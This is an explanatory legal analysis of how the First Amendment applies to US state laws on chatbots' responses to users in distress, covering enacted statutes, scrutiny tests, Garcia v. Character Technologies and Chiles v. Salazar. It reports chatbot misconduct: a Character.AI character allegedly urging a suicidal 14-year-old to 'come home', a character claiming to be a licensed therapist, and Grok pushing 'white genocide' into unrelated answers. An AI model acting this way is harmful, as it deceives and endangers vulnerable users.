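# Free speech limits on laws governing how AI chatbots respond to people in distress

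## What the laws require and how courts test rules about speech

Since 2025, American states have passed laws on how AI chatbots must respond to people who show signs of mental distress or suicidal thinking. Typical laws require the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, to tell users they are talking to software, refer suicidal users to a crisis line, or keep the chatbot from posing as a therapist. These duties affect model output, the text or voice that an AI model produces in reply to a user. The First Amendment to the United States Constitution limits the government's power to forbid or compel speech, but courts have not yet settled how that limit applies to a chatbot's words.

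Suppose that an adult writes to a general chatbot, late at night, that life is no longer worth living. The chatbot is an ordinary assistant, which the same person uses for recipes and work email. Nobody sold it as a companion or a therapist. The user mentions no plan and asks for nothing in particular. A state that wants to influence what happens next could require the operator to:

- test the model before release, to see how it responds to messages like this one
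- show a notice that the user is talking to an AI
- give the number of a crisis line, such as the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline
- end the conversation, or keep certain content out of it, such as descriptions of methods or anything resembling therapy
- alert a person, who might be an employee, a relative or a police officer
- report to a state agency how often such conversations occur and what the operator did about them

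Each duty raises a different constitutional problem. A crisis-line duty requires the chatbot to say something, a content ban prohibits it from saying certain things, and a pre-release test takes place before any conversation.

### What states have enacted

The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year in its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). An earlier edition (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) counted 98 bills in 34 states in mid-March. That edition's key is a fair guide to which duties recur. Many bills require regular notices that the chatbot is not human. Many also require "harm detection and response", which usually means spotting talk of self-harm and pointing the user to a hotline. Some of these bills require an emergency report to law enforcement. Other bills restrict advice that would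 normally come from a licensed professional, keep sexual or self-harm content from minors, or limit designs that foster emotional attachment. The current edition adds columns for risk assessments, independent audits and testing.

Far fewer bills have become law, and the counts depend on the definition. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that, by September 1, 2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, roughly those that sustain a human-like relationship with a user. New York and California acted first, in 2025. New York's law took effect that November. California's SB 243, which combines AI notices with a crisis protocol and extra rules for minors, took effect on January 1, 2026 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Hawaii's 2026 law is also in force. Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon,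 Rhode Island and Washington passed laws in 2026 that take effect in 2027. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) uses a looser category, "companion-chatbot or similar laws," and counts fourteen states for 2026 alone. Republicans controlled eight of those state governments and Democrats six.

At least eight more laws deal only with chatbots that offer mental health care or claim to. Nevada, Utah and Illinois acted first, in 2025, and Tobey and colleagues list Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont as following them. In October 2025, California adopted a narrower law, AB 489. It bars developers and operators from implying that an AI system's advice comes from a licensed health professional, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

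Two more laws, both about minors, followed in the fall of 2026. On September 10, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, which amends SB 243. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes SB 1119 as the only American law that requires operators of companion chatbots to carry out a full risk assessment for child users and submit to independent child safety audits. Operators must also alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). On October 28, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 and prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot interacts with anyone under 18. These include flattery and any suggestion that the chatbot has emotions or opinions (Levy,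 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law also requires operators to check users' ages by more than one method (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

Less of this legislation would reach the adult in the late-night example than its volume suggests, because parental alerts and most content limits apply only to minors. For adults, the twelve companion laws all require a notice that the user is talking to an AI and a crisis protocol, which is a procedure for detecting and responding to signs of suicide or self-harm. Most of the twelve cover only chatbots with human-like features that keep up a relationship over many conversations, and operators of general assistants can dispute whether their products fit that description. The laws of Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover any chatbot that simulates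 human conversation, with exceptions for business tools and other narrow uses. Eichen, in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, puts all of those states except Connecticut in the broadest group.

Colorado's law is probably the most demanding for the operator in this example. Besides having a broad definition, it requires the AI notice to reappear every three hours for all users, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). It also calls for an escalation procedure for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Escalation here means connecting a user in danger with help outside the chatbot, by referring them to a crisis line, handing them over to a human or alerting a third party. The statutes leave largely open which of these an operator must choose, and the choice matters constitutionally because showing a phone number and calling the police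 are very different acts.

### Whom the First Amendment binds

The First Amendment begins "Congress shall make no law," and courts have long applied it to state and local governments too, through the Fourteenth Amendment. It does not bind private companies, so it applies to a rule about chatbots only when government power is behind the rule. An operator may decide on its own that its chatbot will refuse to discuss suicide, or will answer every sad message with a hotline number, and a user who dislikes the policy has no First Amendment claim against the company.

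That power is obvious when a state attorney general fines an operator because its chatbot failed to give a crisis number, since the state is punishing a failure to speak. It is less obvious in a lawsuit between private parties. Suppose the adult in the example dies and the family sues the operator over what the chatbot wrote that night. State law supplies the rule that would make the operator pay, and a state court would enforce it, even though no official has censored anybody.

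Damages for speech are state action, even in a private lawsuit, so the First Amendment limits them. The Supreme Court established this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), after an Alabama jury awarded a city commissioner $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement that supported the civil rights movement. Alabama's highest court thought the Constitution did not apply to a private libel suit. The Supreme Court disagreed because Alabama's courts had applied a state rule that restricted speech, and a large enough award can silence a newspaper as effectively as a criminal fine. Plaintiffs can still win damages for fraud and defamation, but the First Amendment affects what they must prove and in some cases bars the award.

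This analysis assumes that a chatbot's output is protected speech, either because the operator speaks through it or because the user has a right to receive it. Courts have not settled whether it is. If it is not, a state could regulate a chatbot's reply to a person in distress much as it regulates car brakes, and most of the tests below would not apply.

### Content, viewpoint and the levels of scrutiny

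When a law restricts protected speech, a court first asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. The leading modern case, *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), concerned a town that allowed political signs to be bigger than signs giving directions to a church service. The Supreme Court held that the sign code was content-based on its face, even though nobody had shown that the town disliked churches. By that standard, a rule that chatbots must not describe methods of suicide is content-based, however good the reason for it. An operator would say the same of a rule that applies only when a user mentions self-harm.

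A viewpoint-based rule goes further and permits one opinion on a subject while forbidding another. For example, a statute might let a chatbot tell the adult that life is worth living but forbid it to agree that, for some people, it is not. That statute would take a side, even though most people would want the first reply and be appalled by the second, and courts are more hostile to viewpoint-based rules than to any other kind. The problem is almost unavoidable in suicide prevention, because the whole aim is to convey one message and keep out the opposite one. This is also why *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Supreme Court's March 2026 decision on talk therapy, matters well beyond therapy.

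Some rules burden speech regardless of its content, such as a law requiring every chatbot session to pause after two hours. Other rules regulate conduct and restrict speech only as a side effect. Lawyers call this speech incident to conduct. The standard example is a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which also requires an employer to take down a sign reading "White applicants only." Courts are much more lenient with such laws. States defending chatbot rules will describe them as rules about product design or business conduct, while operators will call them censorship.

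The classification determines how hard the court looks at the law. "Scrutiny" is the term for this, and it comes in levels.

| Test | What usually triggers it | What it requires | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A content-based rule, including most compelled speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest | The law falls |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A content-neutral rule that burdens speech, or a restriction on commercial speech | The law directly serves a substantial or important interest without burdening much more speech than needed | Either side may win |
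| Zauderer review | A required disclosure in commercial speech | The disclosure is purely factual, uncontroversial, not unduly burdensome, and reasonably related to the state's interest | The law stands |
| Rational-basis review | A rule on conduct that does not burden protected speech | The law is reasonably related to a legitimate aim | The law almost always stands |

### Compelled speech and commercial speech

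Most of the new duties require operators to add something, so the law of compelled speech matters at least as much as the law of censorship. In its founding case, *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a public school could not force children to salute the flag. The protection against compelled speech also covers companies, and it applies to statements of fact as well as opinion. A law that dictates words is usually content-based, because it changes what the speaker says. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts therefore start with strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive.

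Trade groups now make this argument routinely. NetChoice (2026), which represents large technology companies, relied on both *Barnette* and *Chiles* in its complaint against a Minnesota law requiring mental health warnings on social media. It argued that the law forces platforms to carry the state's message, even if they may add that the message is not their own. Trade groups also raised the constitutional point with New York Governor Hochul before she vetoed a bill in November 2026 that would have made generative AI platforms warn users that their output might be inaccurate. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reported her objection that the bill covered all such systems "regardless of context," including artistic work that nobody takes for fact.

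The main exception to strict scrutiny is for commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes or closely concerns a commercial transaction. Advertising is the clearest example. Courts protect commercial speech less, on the theory that the government's power to regulate a sale gives it some power to regulate how the seller promotes it.

Courts review restrictions on commercial speech under a form of intermediate scrutiny set out in *Central Hudson* (1980). Commercial speech that misleads or promotes something illegal gets no protection. For other commercial speech, a court asks whether the government's interest is substantial, whether the rule directly advances that interest, and whether the rule is more extensive than necessary. In *Central Hudson*, New York had forbidden an electric utility to run advertisements promoting the use of electricity. Saving energy was a substantial interest, but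 New York lost because the ban also covered advertisements for efficient appliances, which made it more extensive than necessary.

The lenient test for disclosure laws comes from *Zauderer* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about what it sells. Judges disagree about how far the test applies beyond correcting misleading advertisements, but disclosure laws reviewed under it usually survive.

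### How the choice of test decides the case

Whether the crisis-line duty in the late-night example is constitutional depends heavily on which test a court applies. Suppose the law requires the operator to display the 988 number when an adult writes that life is no longer worth living.

Under *Zauderer*, the state should win quickly because the hotline number exists, people answer it, and displaying it takes one line on a screen. Under *Central Hudson*, the state must also offer some reason to believe that the referral helps, but a short message at the moment of danger closely fits the problem.

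The outcome under strict scrutiny would be uncertain. Nobody would dispute that preventing suicide is a compelling interest, but the operator would argue that the state could advertise the crisis line itself and leave private speakers alone. That argument succeeded in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices in crisis pregnancy centers, where the Supreme Court said California could have run its own public information campaign. The state has a good reply, that advertising would not reach a person in distress during the conversation with the chatbot. It would still have to support that reply with evidence and show that no less intrusive rule would work.

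The same notice would therefore very likely survive one test but might fail the other. Which test applies depends on whether the court treats the notice as commercial speech. The case for treating it that way is weaker for the 988 number than for "You are talking to an AI," because the number is a fact about someone else's service rather than the operator's own product. The chatbot's reply to a despairing adult also does not propose a sale. A state could plausibly answer that safety information is part of the terms on which the product is sold, but a judge need not accept that argument.

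If the state replaced the phone number with a warning that talking to chatbots can deepen depression, the operator could argue that the claim is disputed, and the *Zauderer* test might no longer apply. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges already informally distinguish disclosures that explain how a product works from those that imply it is harmful. If the state instead forbade the chatbot to discuss the user's despair, *Zauderer* would not apply, because it covers only required disclosures. The state would then have to show that its rule regulated conduct rather than speech, or face strict scrutiny.

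### How a challenge reaches a court

Operators can challenge a law without first breaking it if they face a credible threat of enforcement. They or their trade association can sue the responsible official, often the state attorney general, and ask a federal court to block the law. NetChoice filed its Minnesota case before the law's July 1, 2026 start date. The law requires warnings and crisis-resource information, and the plaintiffs argue that it fails both strict and intermediate scrutiny, as Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported. On November 13, NetChoice brought a similar case over New York's social media labels. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026), which announced the suit, described it as a fight against state-scripted messages.

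Such suits are harder to bring when no official enforces the law. SB 243, as California first passed it, lets injured users sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The March tracker by Gluck and Fryc lists private lawsuits as the law's means of enforcement. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), which concerned a Texas abortion law that private citizens enforced, the Supreme Court sharply limited whom a challenger could sue in advance. An operator that objected to SB 243 would need to find an official to sue who had some power to enforce it, or raise the First Amendment as a defense after a user sued.

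A challenger must also decide how much of the law to attack. A facial challenge attacks a law across its applications, while an as-applied challenge attacks its use against one party. Facial challenges can bring broader relief but have become harder to win. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent two social media cases back to the lower courts because nobody had analyzed the full range of what the Florida and Texas laws covered. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, which favors regulation, reads the decision as a rebuke to plaintiffs who sue too broadly. To win a facial challenge under the First Amendment, a plaintiff must show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A crisis-protocol law covers teenagers on romance apps as well as adults using a general assistant, so an operator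 that attacked the whole law would have to account for the teenagers. An operator that attacked only the law's use in conversations like the late-night one would have an easier case to prove but would get narrower relief.

Most rulings in this field so far have been on requests for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while the case goes on. The judge considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and whether fairness and the public interest favor blocking the law. In speech cases, the likelihood of winning tends to decide the other questions, because courts regard even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable.

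A judge who grants this kind of injunction is predicting how the case will end, based on limited evidence. The injunction normally protects only those who sued, or the members of the association that sued for them, and an appeals court may reverse it. A federal judge in Colorado blocked that state's social media warning law in 2025, and Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that NetChoice now cites the order in its New York suit. The order does not bind a judge in New York, and Colorado has appealed it.

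A court's refusal to block a law early in a case also doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, which Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had challenged. He treated the disclosures as commercial speech and applied the *Central Hudson* test, which is stricter than *Zauderer*, but found it too early to decide whether the law required more than necessary. He also wrote that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case develops. The law remained in force while xAI appealed.

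## Whether a chatbot's words are protected speech: Garcia v. Character Technologies

The tests above apply only if a chatbot's output counts as speech. That question came before Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over the death of her son. Conway was probably the first American judge to face the question directly, and in May 2025 she declined to answer it. The case settled before any appeals court could review her order.

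### The death of Sewell Setzer and his mother's claims

Character.AI is an app on which users chat with characters that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals. The facts here come from the mother's complaint. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took them as true in its *Order* (2025), as courts must when a defendant asks them to dismiss a suit at the start.

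Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded the app in April 2023. He mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen, and some of the conversations were sexual. Another character he talked to claimed to be a licensed therapist. Within months he was spending more time alone in his bedroom and had quit his school basketball team. A therapist who knew nothing about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and suspected social media.

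In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and promised the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. He asked what she would say if he could come home right now, and the character urged him to. He took his own life moments later. That last exchange did not mention death, so a crisis protocol that looked only for explicit talk of suicide might have missed it.

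His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence, deceptive trade practices and wrongful death. Three youth organizations supported her with a brief written by University of Colorado law students, as Grigic describes in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*.

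The company replied that the First Amendment barred every claim. Courthouse News reported that the company's lawyers cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Garcia wanted a court order changing how the chatbots worked. According to the think tank AEI, the company argued in its motion that such an order would violate users' right to receive speech.

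### What Judge Conway decided

Conway first held that the company could invoke its users' rights, although litigants normally have to rely on their own. Sellers may often assert their customers' rights. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that barred young men, but not young women, from buying weak beer. Garcia's suit would limit what users could get from Character.AI, so the company was in much the same position as the vendor.

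The company still had to show that its users were receiving protected speech. Its lawyers compared the characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protected in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), and to people on social media. Conway found these comparisons undeveloped and wanted to know how a chatbot resembles those media. A chatbot's text is generated by a kind of AI system called a large language model (LLM), and she wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." She reasoned that speech has to be expressive, and she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was expressive.

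Conway left the question of protection open until the parties had gathered evidence, but people often took her decision for a ruling that chatbot output has no protection. Courthouse News wrote that she had said large language models "are not speech," and NetChoice, which supported the company, described the ruling in similar terms. The delay still helped Garcia, because her case survived a defense that could have ended it immediately.

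A footnote adds that a chatbot is not a person and has no rights of its own. It cites a 1983 decision about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners did not want to pay for a business license. According to Bomboy (2025), in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Garcia's lawyers had emphasized the decision, and the company had dismissed it as a joke that never considered listeners. The footnote matters little because the dispute is about the rights of the people who use the software and the companies that make it.

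Conway's ruling on product liability may matter more for chatbot laws. She let those claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check ages or its characters' human mannerisms, but not where they concerned the ideas in the conversations. A state could use that distinction to defend a duty to test a model or to build a system that detects crises. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2025) calls the distinction illusory because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does. His objection is convincing for the mannerisms, since a character that writes "Uhm" to seem nervous is using words. It is less convincing for an age check, which works the same way whatever the characters later say.

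### The failed appeal and the settlement

A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court usually has to wait until the end of the case to appeal. The judge can allow an earlier appeal on a debatable legal question that controls the case if answering it might end the case sooner. Character Technologies asked for this permission, and several groups filed briefs in support in June 2025. One of them, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025), warned that early rulings on new technology tend to become defaults. Its example was a 1997 decision that gave internet companies broad immunity for what their users post. Hundreds of courts later followed that decision.

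Conway refused, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) noted when it published its own brief. The case moved to the exchange of evidence, where the company could have tried to show how its staff shaped what the characters said.

Garcia settled with the company, its founders and Google before the case got that far, as a court filing of January 7, 2026 showed, according to Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Conway's order therefore binds no other judge, though lawyers can cite it as persuasive authority.

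### X.AI v. Ellison and other later cases

The same question has come up in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. In the fall of 2026 she told a federal court in Florida that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

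A case about images has gone further up the courts. In May 2026, Minnesota enacted a law against AI "nudification" that bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photo. Penalties can reach $500,000. xAI, whose Grok chatbot has an image tool, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in late July, days before the law took effect. It objected, among other things, that the definition of an intimate part covers body parts that people routinely show in public, as Fortune (2026) reported.

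Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block the law. His *Order* (2026) of July 31 denied emergency relief because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On September 4 he denied a preliminary injunction. According to passages quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), he doubted that xAI faced irreparable harm because a company that truly feared it would have sued sooner. He added that the public interest strongly favored the state. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026).

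On October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, put the law on hold while xAI appeals, as reported in MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Such relief depends partly on who is likely to win, so the order may be a sign that the judges take xAI's argument seriously. It may also mean that they disagreed with Frank about the delay. In February the same court had counted a delay against a Minnesota legislator who challenged the state's ban on election deepfakes, but she had waited 16 months, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) explains.

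Even a full ruling might offer little guidance on chatbots that talk to people in distress. The Minnesota law protects a third party, the person in the photo, who never agreed to the image. The user of an image tool also asks for a specific picture, so the result looks more like the user's own work than a chatbot's reply does. The court could also decide the case on the breadth of the statute. Minnesota argues that xAI has challenged the whole law while effectively conceding that many of its applications are constitutional, which is a problem for facial challenges under *Moody v. NetChoice*.

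### The argument that nobody is speaking

The first argument against protection is that no person intended the chatbot's words. A novelist chooses what a character says, but nobody at Character Technologies chose what the Daenerys chatbot sent to Sewell Setzer. A language model builds each reply piece by piece from patterns learned in training, and the user is often the first person to read it.

Garcia's lawyers argued that a machine without sentience or cognition cannot mean anything by its words. They relied on *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the flag-burning case, in which the Supreme Court asked whether the defendant had intended to convey a particular message. Conway agreed with the company that this test applies to conduct rather than words, which only partly resolves the objection. The Supreme Court has said that speech needs no clear message to be protected, since otherwise the First Amendment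 would not cover Jackson Pollock's paintings or Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse, but those works were made by people, not machines.

The law professor Peter Salib developed this argument in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that companies build general chatbots to be able to say almost anything, so a particular output does not express their views. Salib was writing with a view to AI safety laws, which strong speech protection for outputs could block.

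If a chatbot's output is nobody's speech, it looks more like the behavior of a product. One of Garcia's lawyers, Meetali Jain, told MLex that a chatbot's words lack the expressive intent that people put into a book or a song. Her organization's statement, Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), described the core issue as whether the language model is a defective product. Courts have held publishers of faulty aeronautical charts, which people use as tools, liable as manufacturers. But in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after two readers relied on it and became seriously ill. A chatbot's unit conversions for a recipe are arguably like the charts, but a conversation about whether life is worth living is much more like the mushroom guide.

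The best judicial support for this side comes from *Moody*. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court's majority said that selecting and arranging other people's posts is expressive, even when algorithms carry out the platform's rules. It did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online, with no content standards of their own. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about the possible limits of its reasoning. In her view, an algorithm that removes posts supporting a certain position carries out a human choice. She was less sure about cases where a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to determine what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like this second example.

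The comparison is loose. Barrett was discussing software that removes what other people have written, while a chatbot composes new text, and she said only that the constitutional implications "might be different." FIRE also stressed that she wrote only for herself. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticizes the comparison in its discussion of Conway's ruling. But Barrett's question about how much human choice remains in the result is worth asking about chatbots, and the answer varies by output.

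### The developer's expression

Those who argue that a chatbot's words are protected speech point to the choices people make in developing it. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), another digital rights group, describes how developers select the training data and write rules for the model's behavior. Developers then pay reviewers to rate draft answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more common. Many developers also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation.

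Some of these choices carry a message. The brief cites the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, which brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions because programmers had told it to emphasize the subject. FIRE compares developers to the parade organizers in *Hurley* (1995), who did not write every marcher's banner but had a right to decide who marched. A federal court in New York accepted a related argument in *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), holding that the First Amendment protected a Chinese search engine that left pro-democracy material out of its results, because the results reflected editorial judgment.

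This argument is strongest when the operator has made its own decision about the subject of the law. Suppose the operator in the late-night example has decided that its assistant should let a despairing adult talk for a while before mentioning a hotline, and has written instructions and trained the assistant to do that. A state that requires the hotline number in the first reply would override a real editorial choice, even though no employee saw the conversation.

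The developer's argument is weakest for output that nobody planned, which includes the replies that legislators most want to prevent. If a chatbot breaks its operator's rules by encouraging a suicidal user, the reply hardly expresses the operator's judgment. FIRE cites *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, in which a federal court in Illinois rejected claims in April 2025 that video games had addicted a player. The court reasoned that people had developed the algorithms, which generated words and images that their creators intended. That reasoning fits a scripted game better than a language model.

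Goldman suggests that Character Technologies emphasized its listeners partly to avoid calling itself the publisher of the chatbot's words, which could hurt it in a defamation suit. FIRE, by contrast, uses defamation to argue that chatbot output is speech, since output cannot defame anyone unless it is speech, and people are already suing over it. In July 2026 Google failed to end one such case, brought by the activist Robby Starbuck (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Judges may find it awkward to treat a chatbot's sentence as a statement in defamation cases but as a mere mechanism when a state wants to control it.

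### The user's expression

Sometimes a chatbot's output is the user's own speech. Someone who asks a chatbot for a polite email to a noisy neighbor, then edits and sends it, is using the chatbot much as earlier writers used typewriters. FIRE cites *Kohls v. Bonta*, a 2024 ruling that blocked a California law on election deepfakes. The case supports protecting users' speech better than it supports protecting chatbot output generally, because the plaintiff was a person who had used AI to make political parody.

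CDT and EFF stretch the idea further, arguing that a user who shares distress with a chatbot set up to be comforting has implicitly told it to offer comfort. They also cite a journalist whose questions led Microsoft's chatbot to describe secret, destructive desires. They treat those replies as reflecting his wish to create such speech, even though he had not realized he was giving those instructions. It is hard to see how a person expresses a message he did not know he had asked for.

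The theory that users co-author a chatbot's replies has limits. When an adult writes to a chatbot late at night that life is no longer worth living, the message is obviously the adult's own speech, and a law that punished people for writing it would be hard to defend under the First Amendment. The reply is less clearly the user's speech, because the user wrote to get a response. In *Garcia*, the theory would also make a 14-year-old the co-author of the words that his mother blames for his death, a conclusion few judges would want to reach.

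### The right to receive information

The law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson make a third argument, which does not require identifying an author. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), they accept that developers may have rights in what a model produces, but they put more weight on users' rights to listen and to speak.

The Supreme Court has protected listeners for decades. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the rights of the American recipients, so it did not need to decide whether foreign governments had any. An adult who asks a chatbot about despair is in a similar position to Lamont because both want a particular communication from a known source.

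A skeptic can reasonably answer that people wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*, and that in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), which protected consumers' access to advertised drug prices, the Supreme Court remarked that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker." The right to receive information also cannot extend to everything that people learn from. People learn from thermometers, and nobody thinks a law on thermometer accuracy needs strict scrutiny. The reply is that a chatbot produces sentences, about the same subjects as books and conversations. Goldman considers this decisive because, in his view, speech is simply stringing words together.

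Much of the support for protecting chatbot output comes from fear of government control. EFF warns that without protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize the administration. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, likewise argues that protecting AI output is clearly better than letting the government determine what AI may say. Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, rejects this argument. He told Bloomberg Government, in *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, that chatbot output is not meant to communicate a person's thoughts. But a court that accepted his view without qualification would have trouble explaining why a state could not forbid chatbots to discuss abortion or the governor's record.

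For that reason, the listener's argument probably has the best chance in the higher courts, but it is most uncomfortable to make in cases like *Garcia*. Goldman thinks Conway was plainly wrong about speech but still finds it troubling to celebrate the right to receive speech when the listener was allegedly addicted to it and used it to harm himself.

### Whether listeners' rights help against a duty to add words

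If users' rights are the only basis for protecting output, an operator can challenge some duties much more effectively than others. A law that keeps words out of a conversation limits what users can receive. If a state forbade a chatbot to discuss the adult's despair, the operator could argue, as Character Technologies did, that its users have a right to that conversation. It would not need to show that anyone at the company had chosen the words.

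A duty to add words is harder to attack on the basis of listeners' rights. An adult who gets the 988 number along with a reply loses nothing and learns something useful. *Barnette* protects the person who is compelled to speak, and a company that presents itself only as a channel to its listeners has given up much of its claim to that protection. *Zauderer* also supports such a duty, since it treats commercial speech as valuable mainly because it informs consumers. Nor do listeners have a general right to be spared unwanted messages. In *Public Utilities Commission v. Pollak* (1952), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint from streetcar passengers in Washington, D.C., who objected to the radio programs that the transit company played on board.

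Even so, if a crisis protocol replaces the reply with a hotline number or ends the conversation, the user no longer gets the answer the model would have given. The same happens if the state's text appears so often that the conversation becomes useless. A law is therefore easier to defend if it requires the number alongside the reply rather than in place of it.

Operators also have an argument against words a law requires them to add that does not depend on *Garcia*. The company's staff write a fixed banner such as "You are talking to an AI" and put it on the screen, so the company can object to it as compelled speech even if the judge thinks the model's output is nobody's speech. The case would then depend mostly on the rules for commercial disclosures. Whether output is speech matters much more when a state tries to control the model's own sentences, for example by requiring it to urge a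 despairing user to seek help or forbidding it to offer anything that resembles therapy.

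## Professional speech: Chiles v. Salazar

In *Chiles v. Salazar*, the Supreme Court badly weakened the argument that states can forbid chatbots to offer anything resembling therapy because therapy is medical treatment, which states have long regulated. On March 31, 2026, the justices sided 8 to 1 with a Colorado counselor who wanted to give young clients a kind of talk therapy that her state prohibits. The case did not involve software, but companies that object to AI laws already cite it.

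### California's notices and NIFLA v. Becerra

The Supreme Court laid the groundwork for *Chiles* eight years earlier, in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), or *NIFLA*. The case concerned crisis pregnancy centers, mostly Christian organizations that offer pregnancy tests and counseling and try to dissuade women from having abortions. California required licensed clinics to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, prenatal care and abortion, and to give them a county phone number. Unlicensed centers had to state, in 48-point type at the entrance and again in their advertisements, that they had no medical license and no licensed provider in charge.

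A federal appeals court had upheld the clinic notice as a rule about "professional speech," meaning speech by people who provide personalized services under a state license. Several appeals courts had given such speech less protection. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for five justices, refused to recognize the category. He wrote that governments have often manipulated what doctors tell patients, and that professionals disagree in good faith about many things, including the ethics of assisted suicide. He also thought the category had no clear boundary, which would let a state reduce anyone's freedom of speech by requiring a license. The category could cover barbers and bartenders, and one court had already applied it to fortune tellers.

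Thomas kept two exceptions that can apply to professionals, though neither depends on the speaker being one. States may require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech, as in *Zauderer*. They may also regulate professional conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech. His main example was the informed-consent law that the Court upheld in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which required Pennsylvania doctors to explain an abortion and its risks before performing one.

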